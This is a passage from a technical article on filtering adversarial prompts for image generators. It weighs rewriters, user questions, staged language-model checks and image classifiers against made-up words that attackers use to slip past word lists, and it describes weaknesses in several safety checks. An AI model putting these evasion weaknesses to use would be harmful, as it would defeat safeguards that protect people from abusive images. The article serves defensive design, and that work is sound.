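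The rewriter had instructions to soften the sensitive words in those prompts. A rewriter that only had to explain "keeshond" would have less need to change the rest of the prompt, so 44% is probably too pessimistic an estimate for unknown words.

A rewriter can also look at the picture. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, used a model that accepts both text and images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 first draws the user's prompt. The model then receives the prompt and the picture, and either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt for another attempt. They tested this on 300 prompts from I2P, the collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures:

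| Rewriter | Inappropriate pictures | Match with the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | not given |
| Text only | 24% | 0.230 |
| Text and picture, one round | 18% | 0.233 |
| Text and picture, up to three rounds | 13% | 0.212 |

The last column is an automatic score, and higher is better. The improvement may be slightly exaggerated, because one of the two detectors that counted inappropriate pictures also supplied the reward in training.

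This approach suits made-up words, since the model can detect a bird in the picture even if it can't interpret the word. But it rewrote far too much. About half of the first pictures were acceptable, yet the model kept only 8% of them. A larger version kept 37%, and its pictures matched the users' prompts better, with almost the same share of inappropriate pictures (19% after one round). Every extra round also requires generating another picture.

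### Asking the user

The filter can resolve most typing errors by asking the user a question such as "Did you mean bridge?" For a rare word, the service could ask the user for a description and use that in the prompt instead, so that "keeshond" becomes "a fluffy grey dog". The service can then run its other checks on the description, and the unknown word never reaches the generator.

An attacker can falsely say that "uccoisegeljaros" is a surname. This does harm if the service takes the answer as permission to use the original string, but not if it replaces the string with the answer, because the generator then draws a person with that surname, or nothing in particular. For a name that should appear as lettering, such as "Esmae" on a birthday card, a service could accept the unknown word only as text to draw, but it would then rely on the generator to keep the lettering separate from the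 subject of the picture.

Frequent questions are also annoying. At the 26% rejection rate from the earlier example, the user would have to answer one for about a quarter of prompts. A system with web access could look the word up first and ask the user only if it found nothing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can already search the web and develop a basic prompt before drawing, although OpenAI presents this as a way to get better pictures rather than as a safety check.

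### Sending the prompt to a second check

An unknown word could also trigger a slower and stricter check, such as a language model that judges the whole prompt. The following numbers are invented. As before, 1,000 of a million prompts are adversarial, and the word list flags 600 of those along with 26% of the legitimate prompts. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the adversarial prompts it receives and wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate ones:

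| Design | Adversarial prompts missed | Legitimate prompts rejected | Second checks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every prompt with an unknown word | 400 (40%) | 259,740 (26%) | 0 |
| Run the second check if there is an unknown word | 460 (46%) | 12,987 (1.3%) | 260,340 |
| Run the second check on every prompt | 100 (10%) | 49,950 (5%) | 1,000,000 |

The staged design misses 60 more adversarial prompts than outright rejection does, but it avoids blocking nearly 247,000 legitimate ones. Most services would presumably accept that trade. However, the staged design cannot catch more adversarial prompts than outright rejection, because its second check only decides which flagged prompts to release. The 400 adversarial prompts made of listed words are not flagged, so they never reach that check.

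This weakness grows once attackers adapt. If they all switch to dictionary words, as Yang and colleagues' program did, the first two designs catch nothing but still reject the same legitimate prompts. The third design still catches 900, if the second check works as well on the new prompts.

One compromise is to run the second check on every prompt and set a stricter limit for those with unknown words. In this example, those prompts are about four times as likely to be adversarial as the others (0.23% against 0.05%), so a slightly stricter limit makes sense. But once attackers switch to dictionary words, an unknown word becomes a sign that the prompt is legitimate, and the stricter limit only hurts ordinary users.

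The main reason to run the second check on only some prompts is the time it takes, which may be short. The language model that Liu and colleagues tested as a judge took 0.38 seconds per prompt. OpenAI reports that one version of Images 2.6 can generate a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. The two surely ran on different hardware, but by these figures, checking every prompt would add about 6% to the fastest generation time.

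A service's results depend on how it combines its checks as well as on how good each check is. In the staged design, the service rejects a prompt only if it fails both checks. If failing any one check is enough for rejection, each added check makes wrongful refusals more common. OpenAI (2025) measured this for the image generator in GPT-4o, where the chat model can refuse a request before the other checks run. Adding the chat model's refusals lowered the share of unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

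### Checking the picture

A service could check the finished picture instead of interpreting the unknown word. Millière suggested applying a blocklist to the picture. To do this, the service could use CLIP to find the words whose embeddings are closest to the picture's, then check whether any of them are on the list.

Image checks make plenty of mistakes of their own. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGuard*, list results for four of them from an earlier study:

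| Image check | Harmful pictures caught | Flagged pictures that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in check | 52% | 59% |
| Q16, a classifier based on CLIP | 73% | 49% |
| Q16 after further training | 83% | 77% |
| A classifier with separate outputs for five kinds of harm | 78% | 87% |

Stable Diffusion's built-in check lets violent pictures through because all 17 of its forbidden concepts relate to nudity. Researchers found this by working out the concepts' names, since the developers had published only their embeddings. The check also compares the embedding of the whole picture, so a forbidden subject that fills a small part of a busy scene may not raise the similarity enough to be blocked.

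DiffGuard, a text classifier, caught 95% of harmful prompts, and 94% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. El Khader and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the image checks. The comparison is not quite fair, because judging whether a prompt asks for something harmful is a different task from judging whether a picture shows it.

Some harms are also hard to see in a picture. According to *OVERT*, FLUX1.1-Pro, which relies on an image check, refused 97% of harmful prompts about violence but only 10% of those that violated an individual's privacy. An image check may not flag a picture of an identity document if it can't identify whose details the document shows. FLUX1.1-Pro also refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts that sounded violent. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has only an image check based on CLIP similarity, made the opposite error, refusing 2% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the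 harmful ones.

Image checks can also miss harmful text drawn in the picture. In *TY=>0* (July 2026), Xie, Zeng and colleagues found that Q16 missed 78% of adversarial cases and rejected 7% of harmless ones, while a check based on CLIP missed 95% and rejected 1%. The harm in that test was in the drawn text, which neither check was built to read, so the results are weak evidence of how well they recognise forbidden objects or scenes. This weakness matters more now that generators can draw long passages of legible text.

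An image check therefore complements a prompt filter well when the forbidden subject is something visible, such as a bird. But it takes more computation, because the service has to generate a picture before it can refuse to show it.

### How the choice depends on the generator

The problem with unknown words is clearest in generators steered by CLIP, as Ye and colleagues' results with macaronic words show. These generators have no language model that could explain a strange word, so their operators must add one or rely on an image check. Replacing unrecognised words with a neutral one takes fewer resources, but it ruins requests that contain names.

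T5's encoder can't write out an explanation either. It is still unclear how well macaronic words work on a generator that uses only T5 to encode prompts. FLUX.1 uses both T5 and CLIP, so a string that has no effect through T5 might still have one through CLIP.

If a service uses a large language model as its encoder, it could prompt that model to explain the unknown word, then check the explanation and encode it in place of the word. Using the same model for the explanation and the picture should make them more likely to agree than using a separate filter would. They could still differ, because writing an explanation and producing an embedding are different tasks.

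Some systems generate images with the chat model itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. Filters that read the output of a separate text encoder would need changes to work in such a system, but checks on the text and the finished image still apply.

A vocabulary filter probably makes the most sense on a service that rewrites every prompt. The service could check the rewritten text against the word list and, when it finds an unknown word, have the rewriter replace it with a description in common words. The user would never see a rejection, and most made-up words would not reach the generator. Names would need an exception. Plain descriptions of forbidden subjects would still pass the filter, so the service would need other checks for them.

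Rewriting without such a step doesn't seem to be enough. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts by default (*OVERT* had to add a special instruction to stop this in its tests), yet Ye and colleagues still report a 65% success rate for macaronic words there. The rewriter may have copied the strange word into the new prompt, or deciphered it in a way the later checks missed.

### What services disclose

OpenAI has published more about its checks than most companies. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes refusals by ChatGPT, followed by classifiers that examine the prompt. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI relies on models that judge whole requests and finished pictures, and its system card doesn't list a vocabulary filter.

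In the card's results, the checks also mattered much more for some subjects than for others. On test prompts meant to produce sexual pictures, the main version of the model generated a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the checks blocked 89.1%. On political prompts it generated a safe picture 90.4% of the time, so the checks had little to block. The largest share of forbidden pictures that got through was 2.86%, for prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, although OpenAI cautions that some categories had few prompts.

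Much less is known about Midjourney's filter. El Khader and colleagues found no public documentation of how it works, only suggestions that AI moderators block particular words such as "blood". A simple blocklist with that entry would also reject a prompt for a blood orange. No major image service appears to have said it uses a vocabulary filter, though a company could run one without announcing it.
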